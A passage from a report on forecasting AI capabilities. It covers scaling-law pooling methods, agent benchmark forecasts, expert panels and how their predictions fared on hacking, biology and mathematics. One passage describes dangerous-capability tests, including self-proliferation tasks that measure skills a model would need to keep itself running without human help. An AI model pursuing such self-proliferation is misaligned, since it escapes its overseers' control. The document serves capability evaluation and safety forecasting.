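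expected score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = a + b·log(6st)

Here γ is the score from random guessing, a is the level of the curve and b its slope.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) used the same a and b for every family, which is complete pooling. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gave each family its own a and b on each test, which is no pooling. The second paper noted that analysts often have only three to five models per family to fit such a curve. Its experiments mostly predicted an existing model's score on a new test from that model's scores on other tests, which doesn't help someone forecast a model that hasn't been trained yet.

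Polo and colleagues took a middle course. They assumed that a few underlying skills determine a model's scores on all tests, and that extra size or data raises each skill by the same amount in every family. Families differ only in their intercept, which represents how efficiently a developer turns compute into skill. For each skill,

θ = a_f + b₁·log s + b₂·log t + b₃·log s·log t

where a_f is the intercept of family f. Each test's η is then a weighted sum of the skills plus a constant for how easy the test is. Because the slopes are shared, a single small model is enough to estimate a family's intercept. The method also has far fewer quantities to estimate. With 12 tests, three skills and 30 families there are 159, compared with 396 if each family has its own intercept on every test.

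In Sloth, the intercepts are separate numbers with nothing to hold them together. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, kept the equation for θ and added one assumption:

a_f ~ N(0, Σ)

The intercepts now come from a shared normal distribution, whose covariance matrix Σ describes how much families vary and how strongly a lead in one skill correlates with a lead in another. This is partial pooling in the full sense, with families in place of generations. It suits the data because the 285 models in the study belong to 170 families, and most families have only one model.

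An invented example shows how these approaches differ. Suppose the shared curve predicts that a new large model will score 50% on a test where guessing earns nothing. The only earlier model in its family scored 1.5 higher on the log-odds scale than its compute implied. True intercepts vary across families with a standard deviation of 1, and the earlier model's results estimate its family's intercept with a standard error of 0.5. The weight on those results is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

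| Treatment of families | Estimated lead of this family | Forecast for the large model |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for all | 0 | 50% |
| Separate curve for each | needs at least two models | none |
| Shared slopes, separate intercepts | 1.5 | 82% |
| Shared slopes, intercepts from one distribution | 1.2 ± 0.45 | 77% (68% to 84%) |
| The same, with no earlier model in the family | 0 ± 1 | 50% (27% to 73%) |

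The ranges cover one standard deviation of uncertainty about the intercept. Only the shared distribution gives a sensible range for a family nobody has tested. Polo and colleagues say the main limitation of Sloth's predictions is that they require at least one model from the family.

This statistical model omits two terms from the previous section's equation: one for each AI model's departure from its family's line, and one for release date. Without the first, every member of a family lies exactly on the family's line, apart from separate noise on each test, so the forecast can't account for a large model that beats the line on every test at once. Without the second, Cai and colleagues treat old and new families as draws from the same distribution, although developers learn over time to get more out of the same compute. Forecasters would need to add a trend to use the method for next year's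 models.

The slopes are also less certain than they look. Cai and colleagues found that mathematical skill depended more on the amount of training text than on model size (coefficients of 0.77 and 0.43). Polo and colleagues found that reasoning, which in their analysis included mathematics, depended mainly on size. The two results may be compatible, because Polo and colleagues grouped mathematics with logic puzzles, which Cai and colleagues found to depend more on size. But a forecaster would get different answers from the two studies if the next model were the same size and trained on more data.

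### Prediction errors on models left out

Cai and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones on six held-out models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. The table gives the average absolute error over 12 tests, in percentage points.

| Method | Average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 14.2 | 1.3 |
| Model size and amount of text | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| Compute, plus an intercept for each family on each test | 4.8 | 0.5 |
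| Size and text, plus an intercept for each family on each test | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Sloth, best of eight versions | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Intercepts from a shared distribution, four skills | 7.1 | 0.7 |

Knowing a model's family cut the error by about two thirds, from 14.2 to 4.8 points. This strongly supports using other models in the same family to forecast a new model's scores.

It is weaker support for partial pooling. The most accurate method gave each family its own unpooled intercept on each test. Cai and colleagues say that their method "slightly underperforms" it and defend theirs as easier to interpret, but their error of 7.1 is almost 50% larger than 4.8. The weighting formula makes this result less surprising. These tests contain hundreds or thousands of questions, so a smaller sibling's score is precise and shrinking it gains little. Summarizing 12 tests with four skills also discards whatever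 is peculiar to one family on one test. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the four-skill model's error was 9.5 points and the simple method's was 2.6. On a hard mathematics test, the four-skill model did better, with an error of 3.4 points compared with 8.2. Pooling should help more with a dangerous capability, where test results are few and noisy, but this comparison doesn't test that.

It is also unclear how new the test models were. The paper describes the comparison as leaving out their whole families, but nobody can estimate a family's intercept without data from that family. The fitting data therefore probably included smaller models from the same families, as it did when Cai and colleagues tested their prediction intervals. If so, the errors apply to larger versions of known models. Errors for a new generation would be higher, perhaps closer to those of methods that ignore families.

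Cai and colleagues also calculated 95% prediction intervals, which earlier work of this kind had not included. They report that nearly all the intervals contained the true score, but they don't give a percentage. Six models on 12 tests yield at most 72 intervals, and about 68 of those should contain the true score if the method is sound. This is a weak check because forecasts for the same model tend to miss in the same direction. Most of the intervals' width came from noise in the scores, and little came from uncertainty about the fitted quantities. The intervals were much wider for two tests of difficult reasoning on which larger models did not reliably do better.

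### Forecasting AI agents

The scaling laws above mostly concern question-and-answer tests. Dangerous capabilities more often depend on agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Data on agents are scarcer, and when Polo and colleagues tried to predict results on an agent benchmark, they had to drop the separate family intercepts to avoid overfitting.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of forecasting the best test score at a given time. Each method uses either training compute or release date as its input. Two predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it to a score. That measure is either the first principal component of models' test scores or an Elo rating from a website where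 users vote for the better of two models' answers.

They backtested the six methods on 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and so on. The root mean square errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Route to the test score | From compute | From release date |
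|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step routes. But in a separate comparison that covered all models, not only the best, date was the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute. Developers release weak and strong models in the same month, so date is a poor guide to an ordinary release. At the frontier, date reflects growing compute and also better algorithms, which compute alone does not capture. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because there were few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months.

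All six methods use complete pooling, with a single curve for all developers. The first step also uses only record-setting models, so the forecasts apply to the record and not to a particular release.

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo ratings, because developers no longer publish the compute behind most frontier models. They made a low forecast from their own tests of 17 models with a simple agent program, and a high forecast that also used the best published results. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the simple program solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and with the best public program it solved 62%. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software.

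| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | When a strong score was expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | none | 1, the level of human experts, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

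The dates for the first two benchmarks belong to the high forecast and the date for RE-Bench to the low one.

The high forecast somewhat overestimated performance on software tasks. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the best results before the forecast date and six points below the prediction. The forecast underestimated hacking ability. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of Cybench challenges when given ten attempts at each, ten points more than the forecast for three months later. Neither miss was much larger than the method's backtest error of 9.5 points, which is respectable for a forecast made almost a year ahead.

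The direction of the misses is more informative than their size. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for models that reason at length before answering, and the hacking forecast was too low. They had also noted that far less effort had gone into eliciting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench, so the published Cybench scores understated what models could do. The software forecast assumed that a perfect score was possible, so it will be too high near the top of the scale if some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. To check the low forecasts, someone would have to run the newer models with the same simple agent program.

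### What weakens compute as a predictor in 2026

Scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In 2023 a forecaster could mostly ignore this second stage. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after it, on average. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through long problems, and it can improve the particular abilities it rewards. Training a model heavily on hacking exercises could make it much better at hacking while hardly changing its loss on ordinary text.

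The two family-based methods do not try to predict the effect of later training. Both treat a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families, and Cai and colleagues explain that the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict across families. This approach works when a smaller model has already had the same later training, but it does not help with the first model to receive a new kind of training.

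Compute spent while a model is in use causes a different problem, since the same model scores higher when it can reason for longer or try more often. Repeated attempts are the easier case. If a model solves task j with probability pⱼ on each independent try, the expected share of tasks it solves within k tries is the average of

1 − (1 − pⱼ)^k

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving one task on a test and a 0.1% chance of solving the other, each time it tries. With one try at each task, its expected score is about 25%. With 100 tries at each, it almost certainly solves the first and has about a 10% chance of solving the second, so its expected score rises to about 55%. Polo and colleagues used this calculation with Sloth to predict how three models' mathematics scores would rise with more attempts, before using any results from those models, and the predictions were close. Extra tries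 help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which ones succeeded.

The effect of longer reasoning is harder to forecast. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* varied the length of reasoning on tasks where earlier models had done worse as their training compute grew, and scores mostly stayed flat or rose. On other tasks, designed for the study, longer reasoning lowered scores. More training compute and longer reasoning therefore help and harm performance on different tasks, so no single conversion rate can translate one into the other. A forecaster who has only results from short reasoning should widen the forecast range for long reasoning.

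The largest difficulty is progress in algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This undermines exempting models below a certain amount of compute from assessment. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the compute of the final training run leaves out much of what produced the model.

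If better algorithms triple the value of each unit of compute every year, a forecaster who fits a curve to models from two years ago will underestimate a new model's capabilities as much as if they had understated its training compute by a factor of nine. Adding release date to the equation corrects for this if progress continues at the same pace. However, a forecaster may be unable to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, because frontier models have used more compute almost every year. Including small recent models helps, since they combine new algorithms with little compute.

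Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Whether this matters depends on how consistent the error is. Suppose a developer tripled its compute between two models and gained 10 capability points, but outsiders believed the increase was tenfold. They would conclude that a tenfold increase is worth 10 points, when the true figures imply 21. If they overestimate the next increase in the same way, the errors cancel and the forecast is still right. But if the developer announces that its next run will use ten times the compute, outsiders will predict a gain of 10 points instead of 21.

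### What a developer can do with internal data

A developer knows its model's real compute, size and amount of text, and doesn't need to estimate its own efficiency from other companies' models. It can train a series of small models by the planned method and fit a curve to them alone, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It can also choose which text to measure loss on. A developer worried about hacking could use private records of how experts found and exploited software flaws. An improvement would show up far more clearly in those records than in an average over all text, but they would have to stay out of the training data.

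Developers can also measure very low success rates by making many attempts. If a small model solves a task once in 10,000 tries on average, testers need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That is affordable for short programming problems, and it makes some of the problems that OpenAI had to set aside usable. It is too expensive for a long simulated attack that costs hundreds of dollars per run. Testers would have to split such an attack into steps, measure each step separately, and make an assumption about how often a model that can manage every step can also carry out the whole attack.

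Inside knowledge probably helps most in predicting the effects of reinforcement learning. A developer can apply the planned training to two or three small models, measure how much their hacking scores rise, and see whether the rise grows with size. An outsider usually learns about such training only after the model is released. The developer's estimate will still be rough, because a small model that never succeeds at a task receives no reward and learns little from it, whereas a larger one may succeed often enough to start improving. Small-scale trials could therefore show almost no effect from a method that works very well at full size.

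In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before starting large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal. Outsiders can check a dated prediction against the finished model, even though they can't reproduce the developer's internal curves. A series of such predictions for hacking or biology would also show how far a developer's forecasts of its own dangerous capabilities tend to miss, which none of the studies above could show.

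## Asking experts

A fitted curve reflects only how earlier models performed. Experts may also know that a developer has changed its training method, or that an unreleased model has done something surprising. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning such knowledge into probabilities. The results depend heavily on how the organisers ask the questions, and even people with excellent forecasting records have made large errors about AI.

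### Running a panel

The organisers need a question with a resolution rule, which specifies the published fact that will settle it. "Will the next model be good at hacking?" has no such rule. A better question is "What is the highest score any model will have on the hacking benchmark Cybench by 31 December?", though it should also specify whose results count and how many attempts a model gets. The rule should also cover what happens if the source disappears. The website AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI later analysed, included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion. That question had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April.

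A precise rule can still measure the wrong thing. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. But a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, and who expects 30% of colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 30% for rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains this difference and recommends asking for the probability directly, alongside separate questions that can be scored. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

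Each panellist then writes down quantiles, such as the scores that the model has a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of exceeding. They do this privately because a confident early speaker can sway the others. Next the panellists compare reasons and revise their answers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about a laboratory trial and the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Three months later they showed 65 of them the trial's results and one another's forecasts, and asked again. The forecasts of epidemic risk moved noticeably closer together, but this is weak evidence that they improved, since the respondents had all just read the same material.

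The method used to combine experts' answers affects the estimated danger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half the variation in its experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Suppose two experts fit this pattern. One predicts a capability score of 150 and the other 158, each with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging their quantiles gives a forecast of 154 ± 4 and a 7% chance that the model scores above 160. Averaging their probabilities keeps the disagreement in the forecast, so the standard deviation rises to 5.7 and the chance to 16%. For a dangerous capability, averaging the probabilities is the safer choice.

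Taking the median forecast has a good general record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 questions with known answers by then, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. However, many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which favours the median because it ignores a worried minority. If seven experts give a leap in hacking ability a 1% chance and three who know about a new training method give it 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.7%.

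Finally, the organisers score the forecasts. If a panellist gives q as the quantile at level p and the result is y, a standard penalty is

p(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y is below q

If a panellist gives a 90% quantile of 158, a result of 170 brings a penalty of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points and a result of 150 brings a penalty of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Panellists minimise their expected penalty by stating the quantile they believe, because setting it very high to be safe adds a small penalty every time and setting it too low occasionally adds a large one.

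### What a panel can supply that data cannot

Test results from six generations provide little information about tau, so a panel's judgment can help set its prior. Few people have a feel for a standard deviation, so it is easier to ask panellists how far above the trend a model would have to score for them to call it a one-in-ten surprise. If departures from the trend are normally distributed, dividing each answer by 1.28 gives tau. Answers of 4, 5 and 10 points imply values of about 3, 4 and 8, and the spread of these values shows how wide the prior should be.

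A panel can also judge how alike two generations are. If the last model beat its trend by five points, the organisers can ask panellists how much of that lead the next model will keep. An answer of three points implies a correlation of 0.6 between the two models' departures from trend, which a forecaster can use in the Gaussian process described earlier. A panellist who knows that both models share a base model should give a higher figure.

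The most valuable estimate experts can give may be the chance that the developer has changed its training method. In the worked example, a new model had a 4% chance of exceeding the danger level of 158. If the panel thinks there is a 25% chance of a new method and expects such a method to add six points, the 4% rises to 11%.

Conditional questions can also help a developer decide which tests are worth paying for. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18% when they assumed that AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. Both groups said that beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long research tasks would tell them little, because many already expected it by 2027.

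### Counting the trend twice

Most AI experts have seen the same charts as the statistician, so combining their forecasts with a model's can count the same trend twice. Suppose a hierarchical model predicts 150 with a standard deviation of 4.5, and a panel gives the same figures. If the two forecasts are independent, combining them reduces the standard deviation to 3.2 and the chance of exceeding 158 from 4% to 0.6%. But if the panellists mostly based their answers on the trend, so that the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the combined standard deviation is 4.3 and the chance is 3%, about five times what we would get by assuming independence.

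Published forecasts do overlap in this way. Pimpale and colleagues used curves to predict scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for January 2026. The median answers in the AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025, were 88% and 62%. Both sets of forecasts were too high on software and too low on hacking, so averaging them would have corrected neither error. The agreement on hacking may be partly luck, since Epoch AI's reading of the respondents' reasons suggests that they failed to extrapolate from past Cybench scores.

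A similar problem arises on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where forecasters see the current prediction market price for some questions. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Averaging such a forecast with the market price mostly counts the price twice.

Organisers can reduce the overlap by collecting judgments about tau and similarity before anyone sees the statistical forecast, then showing panellists the forecast and asking what it leaves out. A panellist who says that the developer has doubled its spending on hacking tasks adds information, but one who says that progress has been fast lately is probably repeating what the forecast already includes.

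### The record on capability tests

The most relevant forecasts are those Google DeepMind commissioned for its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong and colleagues. The Gemini 1.0 models it tested could exploit simple web flaws but struggled with hacking that took many steps. According to Listwan's *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril* (2024), the forecasters gave a better than even chance that an AI system would solve all the company's hacking challenges by the end of 2025. They gave similar odds that a system would complete half of the self-proliferation tasks by then, and more than a 75% chance by the end of 2026. These tasks, such as creating email accounts and Bitcoin wallets, test skills a model would need to keep itself running without human help. The forecasters also expected a model to complete half of the self-reasoning tasks around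 2025. Those tasks test whether a model can work out facts about itself and modify itself safely.

These forecasts were well designed and gave a full distribution of dates for each event. But there appears to be no public record of when a model first met these conditions, so outsiders can't score the forecasts. Anyone who commissions such forecasts should also commit to running the same tasks on later models and publishing the date when a model first meets each condition.

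The AI Digest survey is easier to judge. Its 421 participants came mainly through the organisers' newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030. One might therefore expect them to forecast too much progress.

| Benchmark | Best score when forecasting | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
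| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right twice, too high once and much too low twice. On the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to gains near 0% and 100%, the four percentage scores averaged 0.27 higher than forecast, with a standard error of 0.34, so this survey alone does not establish a bias. The typical miss was 0.65, which for a forecast of 50% means a result of about 34% or 66%. A forecaster who uses a panel's median should allow at least that much uncertainty around it.

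Epoch AI gives two likely reasons for the largest miss. Respondents failed to extrapolate, and they were misled by a plausible assumption that developers would hesitate to publish high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Some RE-Bench forecasts were above the test's theoretical maximum of about 1.82, although the survey listed the limits for each task. Organisers should probably put such limits in the question itself.

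LEAP did worse in a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. Its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented there that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one, and three different ones between them. With so few problems, the score is a noisy measure of progress, but the median forecast had still put 33% five years away.

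LEAP's time-horizon question had a similar outcome. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months. The panel would have done better to extend the trend in METR's earlier results, a doubling every four months, which would have given 6.4 hours.

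In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own LEAP forecasts. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected, but the best model had reached 94% by September. He offers two explanations. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. Organisers can easily prevent the second mistake by asking for a capability score and converting it to a test score with the logistic formula.

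The experts' largest misses were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

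In the 2022 tournament, the institute likewise found that experts had given an average probability of only 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four mathematics and language tests, and superforecasters only 9.7%. However, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at an earlier survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their predictions "just right" overall. The recent underestimates may therefore reflect an acceleration that forecasters were slow to believe in, and forecasters could start to overestimate progress if it slows.

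### The record on biology and other real-world effects

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 skilled generalists about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory problems. Participants expected that milestone to be years away, but tests then showed that models had already reached it.

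The two risk figures suggest that the experts thought the milestone was unlikely by 2028. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the milestone is reached can give the milestone at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Medians from different people need not be consistent in this way, however. The experts' main mistake was about what current models could already do, and organisers could have avoided it by running the newest models on the test before sending out the questions.

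If the experts had meant their conditional answers literally, the news should have multiplied their estimate of the risk by five. Nobody appears to have asked the same people again. But the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later in 2025 put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though models had passed the virology test by then. That panel contained different people and more superforecasters, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests caution in assuming that experts will change their forecasts as much as they said they would.

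Parry and colleagues' panel also made the opposite error when forecasting a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% of the first group and 27% of the second would complete all three tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but a true success rate of 27% would almost never produce only four successes among some 77 people.

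After seeing this, the panel expected a repeat of the trial with 2026 models to give a success rate of 7%, and the middle half of the answers ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. This may be an overcorrection, because the trial measured models from one summer and almost everyone now anchored on its result.

The AI Digest survey included questions on OpenAI's risk levels, which fall between a test score and an effect on the world. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its level for hacking from low to medium, 65% for the same rise for autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three happened, and the average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Many respondents had argued that models could not invent new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right, but they overlooked that a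 model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. The laboratory trial casts some doubt on whether models give such help, but it measured what novices did with mid-2025 models, whereas a risk level is a company's judgment of what its model could enable, and a company may raise it as a precaution.

On questions other than safety, the same respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. LEAP panellists mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%.

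Since 2022, benchmark forecasts have mostly predicted too little progress, while errors in other forecasts have had no consistent direction. A forecaster could correct a panel's benchmark forecast upwards, but applying the same correction to a forecast of real harm would have increased the error in the laboratory trial. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives another reason to treat the two kinds of forecast separately. It compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, and finds that at 80% success the benchmark horizons are 33 and 41 times longer than those for real work.

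### Generalists and specialists

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament. Specialists did better on the AI questions, and superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial. The superforecasters' median forecasts for the trial were 8% and 16%, compared with 30% and 40% for virologists, who know the work best. The 15 most accurate people in that study, judged on 12 questions, were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

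Skill may explain less of this than it seems to, because superforecasters gave the lower figures in both cases. This made them less accurate when progress was fast and more accurate when there was no effect. The institute has noticed the same tendency in LEAP, where experts usually predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagree. An exception came in the spring of 2026, when the median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

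A sensible panel therefore includes both specialists and generalists and gives them different work. Specialists know what a training change might do, or which laboratory step novices fail at. Generalists have more practice at asking how often such predictions come true. The tournament also gives reason to be cautious about both groups' forecasts, since individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the median forecast showed no clear advantage over it.

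### AI systems on the panel

A panel can now include AI forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
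| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring comparison used 99 questions on subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The comparison therefore does not measure skill at forecasting AI.

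The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems on ForecastBench rely on market prices and change their forecasts whenever the market moves. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the ForecastBench figures above give the objection some support. Good Judgment's other argument, that professionals lead by a large margin on Metaculus, no longer holds.

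Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecaster can answer hundreds of variations on a question in an afternoon. It could, for example, estimate the expected hacking score for each combination of base model, training method and budget. But these are conditional questions, and about a year earlier the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on those than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to still thought AI forecasters were weaker than the best superforecasters.

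AI systems, like people, have also underestimated AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Adding bots to a panel, even many of them, will therefore not cancel its bias. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best. Bots built on the same few models are likely to make the same mistakes, so an analyst should count them as only a few opinions.

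### News that no past data contain

The best argument for asking experts is that they can respond to an event before there is enough data to fit a trend. When AI Digest first released its survey, the best published score on FrontierMath was 2%, too close to zero to extrapolate from. Then OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. A statistician could have added that score to a curve, but the respondents could also consider that it had jumped because developers had found a way to train models to reason at length, and that other developers would copy the method. Their median forecast of 40% was within one percentage point of the result.

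Experts can also change their forecasts quickly. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes predictions for the year that its author published on 14 January 2026 and, by the following month, already thought much too conservative on software engineering. A survey with a fixed schedule can miss new evidence. METR's new figure arrived three days before LEAP's time-horizon survey closed, after many panellists had presumably answered. A developer who relies on a panel should consult it again whenever a checkpoint result or a new training method changes the picture, and record the date and the news behind each revision.

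The developer's own staff usually have the most relevant news, but they also have reasons to promise progress or play down danger. Todd finds that AI company leaders were the main group to err on the optimistic side, though only slightly. Events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Insiders are therefore worth asking, particularly about planned changes in training, as long as someone outside the company scores their answers.

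## How forecasts of AI hacking ability fared in 2025 and 2026

In the AI Digest survey, forecasters underestimated the best hacking score by 20 percentage points, their largest miss on any benchmark. Hacking is also the dangerous capability for which outsiders can best compare earlier trends with later results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023. Between November 2025 and May 2026, AISI sharply shortened its estimate of how long hacking ability takes to double, then reported two models that exceeded even the revised trend.

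### Two trends and the models that exceeded them

AISI measures progress in hacking with time horizons at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, and it published that figure in December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI had internally shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. An outsider who used the published figure to plan for the spring was therefore assuming slower progress than AISI itself already estimated.

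Other groups' estimates varied just as much. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts. AISI also calculated a doubling time for METR's software tasks, leaving out Mythos Preview.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
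|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | 5.5 times |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 18 times |
| METR's tasks, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 52 times |

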